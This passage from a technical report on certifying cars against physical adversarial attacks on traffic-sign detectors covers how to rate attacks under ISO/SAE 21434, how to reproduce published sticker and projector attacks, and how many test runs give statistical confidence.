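| Moderate, 4 | One piece, within reach from the ground, attached in one minute | In place for one approach |
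| Difficult, 10 | None on the sign | Clear view for one second |

A laboratory can check the installation times by having someone attach the patch to a sign at the right height. The light column covers only how long the attacker has a clear line of sight, because the equipment level already limits the light's strength.

#### Knowledge, expertise and time

These three factors limit the search for a pattern. A layman with public knowledge and one day can use only published patterns and blank pieces of paper or tape. An expert with a week can compute new patterns on public detectors. An expert who also has the carmaker's confidential model can compute them on the car's own detector. The tester can represent each attacker by stating the number of patterns, the computing time and the model used to compute them.

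### From a chosen rating to a threat envelope

The table combines the factors for four attackers. The numbers of patterns are invented.

| | Copies a pattern | Computes on public detectors | Projects images computed on public detectors | Computes on the car's own detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
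| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 1, high | 8, high | 12, high | 22, low |
| Physical limit | Paper or tape, anywhere on the face | Same | 800 lux at 7.5 m | Same as for copying |
| Search | All published patterns and blank patches | 20 new patterns | 20 new images | 100 new patterns |

If the carmaker requires the car to withstand every attack rated high, the threat envelope covers the first three attackers. If it includes attacks rated low, the envelope covers all four. Within a given total, a higher score on one factor leaves fewer points for the others. The projector operator would score 15 with bespoke equipment instead of specialised, and would fall outside the first envelope. The total therefore limits combinations of effort, much as joint limits rule out unachievable combinations of light and distance. The joint limits are still necessary, because no number of points allows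 a projector to give 800 lux at every distance.

The three sticker columns range from 1 point to 22, but the patch has the same area, position and material in each. For stickers, the feasibility rating determines how hard the tester must search for a pattern and gives almost no information about size. The area limit has to come from another source, such as the blank-patch tests or a panel that checks whether people can still read the sign. For projectors and lasers, the equipment level provides a physical limit, though a wide one.

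A rule from Breier and Hou can shorten the list of attacks to test. One attack path dominates another if it can cause at least as much damage and requires no more on any of the five factors. A bag over a stop sign takes no expertise or special knowledge, and an attacker can probably put it on as quickly as a sticker, so it dominates a computed sticker that hides the sign. The sticker adds no risk until the carmaker has dealt with the bag, for example by storing stop signs in a map. A blank patch large enough to hide the sign also dominates a computed patch of the same size. But a bag cannot create a false sign, so it does not dominate any appearing attack.

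### Objections to the ratings

Analysts interpret window of opportunity differently. EVITA's scale uses how long the attacker needs access and the number of targets, Kühr and colleagues use distance, and the mapping above uses installation time and line of sight. The same sticker could get 0, 1 or 4 points under these readings. Greiner and colleagues, whom Breier and Hou cite as critics from within the industry, reported that such differences make the attack-potential method inconsistent and often unrealistic. Breier and Hou also cite Kamtam and colleagues, who found that the factor does not separate remote attacks from physical ones and estimated it by simulation instead of expert judgement. Stating minutes and metres next to the points in a requirement would avoid much of the problem, because a second analyst could see what the first one assumed.

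The objection that effort cannot be a single number is harder to answer. Schröder and Breier reached that conclusion for attacks on machine-learning models in automated driving, and measured the attacker's effort and the extent of the damage with separate indicators. Deriving physical limits from the total makes the problem worse. An expert with a white-box sticker scores 18, excluding elapsed time. A proficient attacker with bespoke equipment scores 20 with almost no time near the road, but 14 with a moderate window of opportunity. The scores of 18 and 14 are both rated medium, although the first attack needs a sheet of paper and the second a purpose-built emitter. A single rating therefore covers very different physical envelopes, and a carmaker could choose the one its car handles best. Testing against every attacker below the chosen total prevents this but requires more tests.

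The method does not separate finding an attack from reusing it. Smart card evaluators score the work of creating and demonstrating an attack separately from the work of repeating it on another card. Breier and Hou recommend rating the person who repeats a known attack, unless evidence shows that the preparation has to start again for each unit. Their reasons apply to stickers. Vehicles can stay in service for well over ten years, and all cars with the same detector are likely to be vulnerable to the same pattern. A published pattern may still fail on a different model, so the analyst has to check that it works there before giving it 1 point.

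They also argue that a manufacturer that rates the feasibility of a hardware attack very low is claiming that the hardware resists it, even if nobody has checked. Under their method, the manufacturer cannot assume resistance without evidence, and for the most serious cases only test results count. A carmaker could apply the same rule to perception and rate the feasibility of a transfer attack high until its own tests show that such attacks fail.

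None of the five factors covers stealth. In the experiment on lane-keeping messages, ud din and Ahmed gave the maximum risk value of 5 both to their hidden attack and to a crude one that sent random values. The car's monitors raised alarms on nearly all samples of the crude attack and at most 2.4% of samples of the hidden one. They propose a corrected value:

$$R_{\text{det}} = 1 + I \cdot F \cdot E$$

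*I* and *F* are the numerical values for impact and feasibility. *E* here is the share of attacked samples that the best monitor misses, not the CVSS score above. The hidden attack's risk stays at 4.91, while the crude attack's risk falls to 1.01.

The formula assumes that an alarm prevents the damage. For a sticker, that depends on how the car responds to the alarm, and braking for a false alarm has its own risk. The value of *E* also depends on the test. For example, the patch detectors described earlier missed nearly all laser-triggered patches while the laser was off. A score for people's suspicion would be even less reliable, so the carmaker should leave it out of the feasibility total and use it only to set priorities.

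### Targeted attack feasibility

The joint working group behind ISO/SAE 21434 is drafting a supplement, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, that brings the ratings closer to a requirement. It introduces targeted attack feasibility, the rating an attack should have after the manufacturer adds its protections. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, describes it as a way for a customer and a supplier to agree on how strong a protection must be. In his outline of the process, each target belongs to a specific protective measure.

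The concept is not part of ISO/SAE 21434. GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) places it in an annex for information only, so a carmaker could ignore it and still comply. Wooderson expected ISO PAS 8475 to be published in the first quarter of 2026, but DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute, lists it as a draft dated July 2026. Breier and Hou describe it as under publication, and no final version appears to be available. A PAS is valid for three years, and ISO can extend it once for another three.

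A target feasibility rating can determine which attackers a test has to include. If the target for a stop-sign detector is "low", any attack that still works must require at least 20 points, so the car has to withstand every attacker with 19 points or fewer. The table applies this rule to the attackers in the example.

| Target | Points a successful attack must need | Attackers the car must withstand |
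|---|---|---|
| Medium | At least 14 | Copier, expert with public detectors, projector operator |
| Low | At least 20 | Also a white-box expert who needs up to a week |
| Very low | At least 25 | Also a white-box expert who needs up to a month |

This conversion is an illustration too, and nothing in the published outlines of the draft suggests that the draft will contain such a conversion. Its advantage is that a laboratory can imitate the attackers by giving one expert a week, public detectors and a printer, and can then count how many of the resulting stickers hide the sign. A failure shows that the car has missed its target, but a pass is weaker evidence because another expert might have found a better pattern in the same week.

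The target has to apply to the detector, not to the whole scenario of a car missing a stop sign. When several attack paths lead to the same result, ISO/SAE 21434 suggests using the highest feasibility among them. Putting a bag over the sign scores 1 point, so the scenario's feasibility rating would stay high however well the detector resisted stickers. A carmaker that added a map could set a separate target for it.

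The draft also covers the cybersecurity assurance level, which sets how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and check a protection. Targeted attack feasibility instead concerns how strong the protection must be. In the current standard's example, the assurance level depends on impact and attack route, and a physical route gives level 1, the lowest, for major harm and level 2 for severe harm. Wooderson (2026), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, describes a proposal in which level 1 requires no cybersecurity assessment and level 2 requires an assessor from outside the team. If an analyst classed stickers as a physical attack with major consequences, the detector could therefore have a demanding target but no assessment of whether it meets that target, unless the carmaker asked for one separately.

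A car that meets its attack-feasibility target at approval may not meet it for long. Suppose the target is a low rating, and the car meets it because a white-box expert needs a month to find a sticker that works, which scores 22 points. Once the expert publishes the pattern, the next attack scores 1 point and the rating becomes high, although neither the car nor the sticker has changed. Breier and Hou would have the manufacturer watch for such publications throughout the support period and reopen its decision when one appears. For a detector, this means testing the new pattern on the car and, if it works, retraining the detector and updating every vehicle that uses it. A requirement that sets an attack-feasibility target should therefore also limit how many days the manufacturer may take to do this.

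## Whether physical attack tests can be repeated

A carmaker that retests a car after a software update has to know whether a changed result comes from the car or from the test. Suppose a printed adversarial patch hid a stop sign from the car's detector on 2 of 20 approaches last year and on 6 of 20 this year. The update may have weakened the detector, but the patch may also have been printed darker this year, or the sunlight may have been brighter. Even if the true rate was 20% both times, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six.

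### Repeating, reproducing and rebuilding

A laboratory repeats a test when it uses the same car, print and site again and gets the same result. Another laboratory reproduces the test when it gets that result with the same prints or print files, the same car software and the same rules for counting successes. It rebuilds the test when it gets that result from the written description alone, with a pattern it computed itself. Because runs vary, two results can be treated as the same if their success rates differ by no more than chance would explain, given the number of runs.

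A carmaker comparing two software versions in-house only needs to be able to repeat its own tests. In a certification scheme with several laboratories, the laboratories must be able to reproduce each other's results. If a regulation doesn't include the attack patterns, laboratories must be able to rebuild them from its text alone.

### Attempts to copy published attacks

Wang and colleagues requested source code for the stop-sign attacks they had chosen for their 2023 driving simulations, but none of the researchers behind the attacks could supply it. Wang's team rebuilt two of the attacks. When they copied the original setup, their version of the stickers by Eykholt's group succeeded in 61.0% of outdoor frames at up to 30 feet (9 metres), close to the 63.5% in the original paper. When they put the sign at the roadside and filmed it along the driving direction, the detector missed it in only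 42% of frames between 4 and 5 metres and 10% between 5 and 10 metres.

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack by Zhao and colleagues by printing the sign images that Zhao's team had shared, which should have been easier than rebuilding the attack. Against the detector Faster R-CNN, however, the signs worked only between 40 and 45 metres, in about 47% of frames. Wang and colleagues suspect that their copy of the detector, which came from a different software package, had different trained parameters. The name "Faster R-CNN" is therefore not precise enough to reproduce a test, and neither is a car's model name without the software version.

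For the 2024 tests on production cars, Wang and colleagues rebuilt three attacks, again without source code but with advice from the original authors. The table gives the per-frame success rates.

| Attack | Original paper | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers by Eykholt's group | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% |

The rebuilt version of Zhao and colleagues' attack was 24 percentage points stronger than the original. Wang and colleagues think the most likely causes are different search settings and different photographs for making the pattern robust. If a standard described this attack only in words, a car could pass at one laboratory and fail at another that followed the same text. These results also make written descriptions look more reliable than they would be for most laboratories, which could not count on the original authors' help.

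Niederhut (2023), in *Area is all you need*, tried to replicate three published clothing patterns designed to hide the wearer from a detector. Niederhut took screenshots of the patterns from the papers' PDF files, had them printed on shirts and filmed a person wearing them. All three patterns had a success rate of 0% against three detectors. Two of the original papers had reported success rates of about 63% and 50% in physical tests against one of those detectors, YOLOv2, and the third reported only simulated tests.

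Niederhut lists several possible causes of the failed replications, including lost detail, wrong size or placement, and the print shop's quality. Conference papers may also contain shrunken copies of the patterns. When Niederhut reduced the test photographs to a quarter of their width, the success rate of a pattern from the same study fell from 89% to 7%. This evidence is indirect because the test shrank the whole photograph, not just the pattern. The failed replications are therefore weak evidence against the original attacks, but a good reason not to rely on a figure in a PDF as a test artefact.

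The study's confidence intervals are also too narrow. Each comes from about 200 frames of a six-second video of one person, and consecutive frames are nearly identical. The intervals therefore don't cover the differences that would arise if the test were repeated with another shirt, on another person or on another day.

### Sources of variation

The table lists the main reasons two tests of the same attack can disagree, how to control each one, and what to record.

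| Source | Control | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Printer and paper | One print shop for all laboratories | Printer, ink, paper, ΔE of the finished print |
| Mounting | Template for position and rotation | Position, tilt and a photograph of each mounting |
| Light | Permitted range in lux | Light-meter reading for every run, time of day |
| Camera firmware and car software | No updates during a test series | Software version, exposure settings if available |
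| Distance error | Satellite positioning with inertial sensors | Distance for every frame |
| Random start of the pattern search | Several starts per pattern | Random seeds, number of starts, result of each |

Printers differ in the colours they can produce, and the effect on an attack is hard to predict. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) studied vehicle roof decals that mislead drone cameras in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, then limited the search for decal designs to colours the printer could reproduce. In simulation, this limit raised the success rate on three of six models of one type and lowered it on two of four detectors. Sets of colours that matched in number, lightness and saturation but differed in hue gave success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%. A laboratory therefore can't assume that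 a poorer printer makes the test easier for the car. Laboratories that can't share a print shop should at least each measure their own printer with such a chart.

Light readings depend on the measurement method. In indoor experiments by Schack and colleagues, a light sensor showed 4 to 61 lux, but the values they calculated from the camera images were 68 to 243 lux. With a fixed exposure time, their printed patch stopped working once the image was bright enough to saturate in places. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), which used a phone, a stereo camera and a dashcam, found that consecutive images of the same static scene differ slightly, with most pixel values changing.

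Small errors in distance can change a detector's confidence as much as the patch does. In the model-car tests of D'Urso and colleagues, the detector's average confidence in an unaltered stop sign was 0.71 at 38 cm and 0.85 at 45 cm. That 7 cm difference changed the confidence more than nearly all of the small patches did. The team recorded each combination once for 15 seconds, which averages out the noise between frames but doesn't show how much the result changes when someone removes and remounts the patch. A laboratory should therefore remount the patch several times during a series.

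Testers can check the recorded distance against the sign's width in the picture. Shrestha and colleagues calculated their camera's height from the known size of an object in the picture. In the running example, a stop sign 39 metres away is 32 pixels wide, so a one-pixel error in measuring its width changes the calculated distance by about 1.2 metres. This check would catch a large error, but it can't replace satellite positioning.

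A pattern search usually starts from random values, so two searches with identical settings produce different patterns. Shrestha and colleagues ran every search from three random starts. Repeating searches is good practice, but three is a small number. Even when two groups of three results come from the same distribution, every result in one group will be higher than every result in the other in one comparison out of ten.

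### Test benches and benchmarks

Some researchers avoid most of these problems by testing in simulation. For *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) imported 23 published attacks into the driving simulator CARLA and ran 48 detectors on the resulting images. Every attack appears in the same weather, with the same sun position, distance and camera angle. The benchmark also includes unaltered scenes and scenes with random noise as controls. Lian and colleagues argue that nobody can match these conditions exactly outdoors. Anyone can rerun the comparison with the public code, but the simulator replaces the printer, the paper and the car's camera. Only three of the attacks target traffic signs.

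*AdvScene*, which places a patch in a digital reconstruction of a real place, compared its predictions with photographs of printed patches in seven scenes. Its success rates agreed with the physical ones to 99.30% overall, against 93.54% for pasting the patch into images. The pasting method predicted high success in close, slanted views where the printed patch almost never worked. Overall agreement above 90% can therefore hide a serious error, so a laboratory using a simulation should check it separately for each range of distance and angle.

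The open-source test bench of Kühr and colleagues standardises the camera instead of the scene. It runs on embedded hardware, covers the whole path from the scene to the detector, and lets a tester change settings at each stage. The team used it to show that high-dynamic-range imaging can reduce the effect of a blinding attack. A laboratory could use such a bench to find out which camera settings matter before it rents a test track, but the final test still needs the car's own camera.

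### How many runs are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each approach and the approaches are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is still 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a success | Highest rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
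| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Verifying the failure limits suggested earlier would therefore take at least 59 runs for hiding attacks (5% limit) and 299 runs for appearing attacks (1% limit).

Most combinations in the production-car tests had three runs and no success, so for each of them a true success rate of up to 63% is still possible. Wang and colleagues write that they could not calculate statistical significance for single combinations because three identical outcomes have no variance, but the formula above doesn't need a variance. They also expected that a few more runs would not change the outcomes, which is plausible because no combination gave mixed results.

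However, that consistency makes the overall success rate less certain. Six successes in 90 independent runs would put the true rate between about 2.5% and 14%. If the three runs of each combination always agree, there are only 30 independent observations, with two successes, and the range widens to between about 1% and 22%.

Shrestha and colleagues handled a similar result more carefully. Their printed decals showed no effect, but they reported that the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, the upper bound for 21 independent trials with no successes. The physical test therefore could not rule out the 12.1% rate their simulation had predicted.

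A rule that allows no successful attacks also often fails cars that meet the limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and the attack succeeds on only 1% of approaches. The table shows how often the car would pass under three rules that each give 95% confidence.

| Runs | Successes allowed | Chance that the car passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% |

The carmaker therefore has a reason to do more runs. Finding a highly vulnerable car takes far fewer runs. If an attack succeeds on half of all approaches, there is a 97% chance that five runs will include at least one success.

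### What the runs cost

Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car to make three runs with each of 14 signs, because they had to drive back to the start after each run and change the signs by hand. At that pace, almost three minutes a run, 59 runs per sign would take about 39 hours. They estimated that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, which implies a faster pace and about 20 hours for 59 runs. They tested only between 1 and 4 pm, so 59 runs per sign would take seven to fourteen sunny afternoons for each car. They suggest testing in an indoor hall with controlled light, but they know of no earlier study of this kind that used one and doubt whether it would represent outdoor conditions.

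All 14 signs were tested at one speed and in one range of daylight. A plan with 20 kinds of approach, like the earlier one, would need 1,180 runs for a single pattern, 59 for each kind. The tester therefore has to choose the most dangerous patterns in simulation or on a bench and test only those on the road. If the choice depends on a few trial runs on the road, those runs should not count towards the 59, because the tester chose the pattern because it succeeded in them.

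Spreading the runs over several prints, mountings and days also helps, because 59 runs with one print on one afternoon show only how that print works in that light. Each afternoon, the tester should test patched, blank and clean signs in random order so that the changing light affects them alike.

### Reference patches or a search procedure

A certifier can give every laboratory the same reference patches, or it can prescribe how each laboratory must search for its own patches. Reference patches are cheaper and easier to reproduce. A laboratory can use them without access to the car's detector, and a carmaker can run the same set after each software update. Results are also comparable between cars and between years, which buyers and regulators would value.

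A published set of attack patterns goes out of date even if no carmaker prepares for it. Niederhut's pattern for YOLOv2 hid a person from that detector in 89% of frames, but it did not hide the person from YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN in any frame. A patch computed for one generation of detectors may therefore be almost useless for testing the next. Carmakers can also tune their software to a published set without bad intent, because adding known attacks to the training data is ordinary good practice.

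A search procedure stays relevant because it produces new patterns for each car. The digital attack in the trial audit by Alagarswamy and colleagues worked similarly, and such a search is easy to repeat on a computer. With printed patches, two laboratories may follow the procedure exactly and still get different results, because only one finds a pattern that works.

The number of random starts determines how often this happens. Suppose one start in ten leads to a pattern that defeats the car.

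| Starts per laboratory | Chance of finding a working pattern | Chance that two laboratories disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 48% |
| 20 | 88% | 21% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 0.4% |

If only one random start in a hundred produces a working pattern, a laboratory that tries 20 starts finds one 18% of the time, and two such laboratories disagree 30% of the time. A procedure should therefore require many starts and use a simulation to decide which results to print. The certifier could also fix the random seeds so that every laboratory computes nearly the same patterns. But if the carmaker knows the seeds in advance, it can compute the patterns too, and the test becomes equivalent to one with a fixed set of reference patches. The certifier can avoid this by drawing the seeds on the day of the test and recording them.

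Disagreement also matters less when the car fails, because the laboratory can give the print and its file to the carmaker or a second laboratory, which can reproduce the failure without repeating the search. A pass produces no such evidence, so the search record (seeds, number of starts and computing time) matters most then.

The best use of reference patches may be to test the laboratories. The certifier could send each laboratory the same prints, with a camera and detector that never change, and compare the success rates. A laboratory whose rate differs by more than chance probably has a problem with its light, mounting or distance measurement. The patches would remain effective because the detector stays the same, and carmakers would gain nothing by training against them. Whether a car passes would then depend on the search. Any pattern that defeats a car could join a second set for retesting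 that car's later software, but only the laboratories and the carmaker should hold the files, because anyone could print a published pattern.
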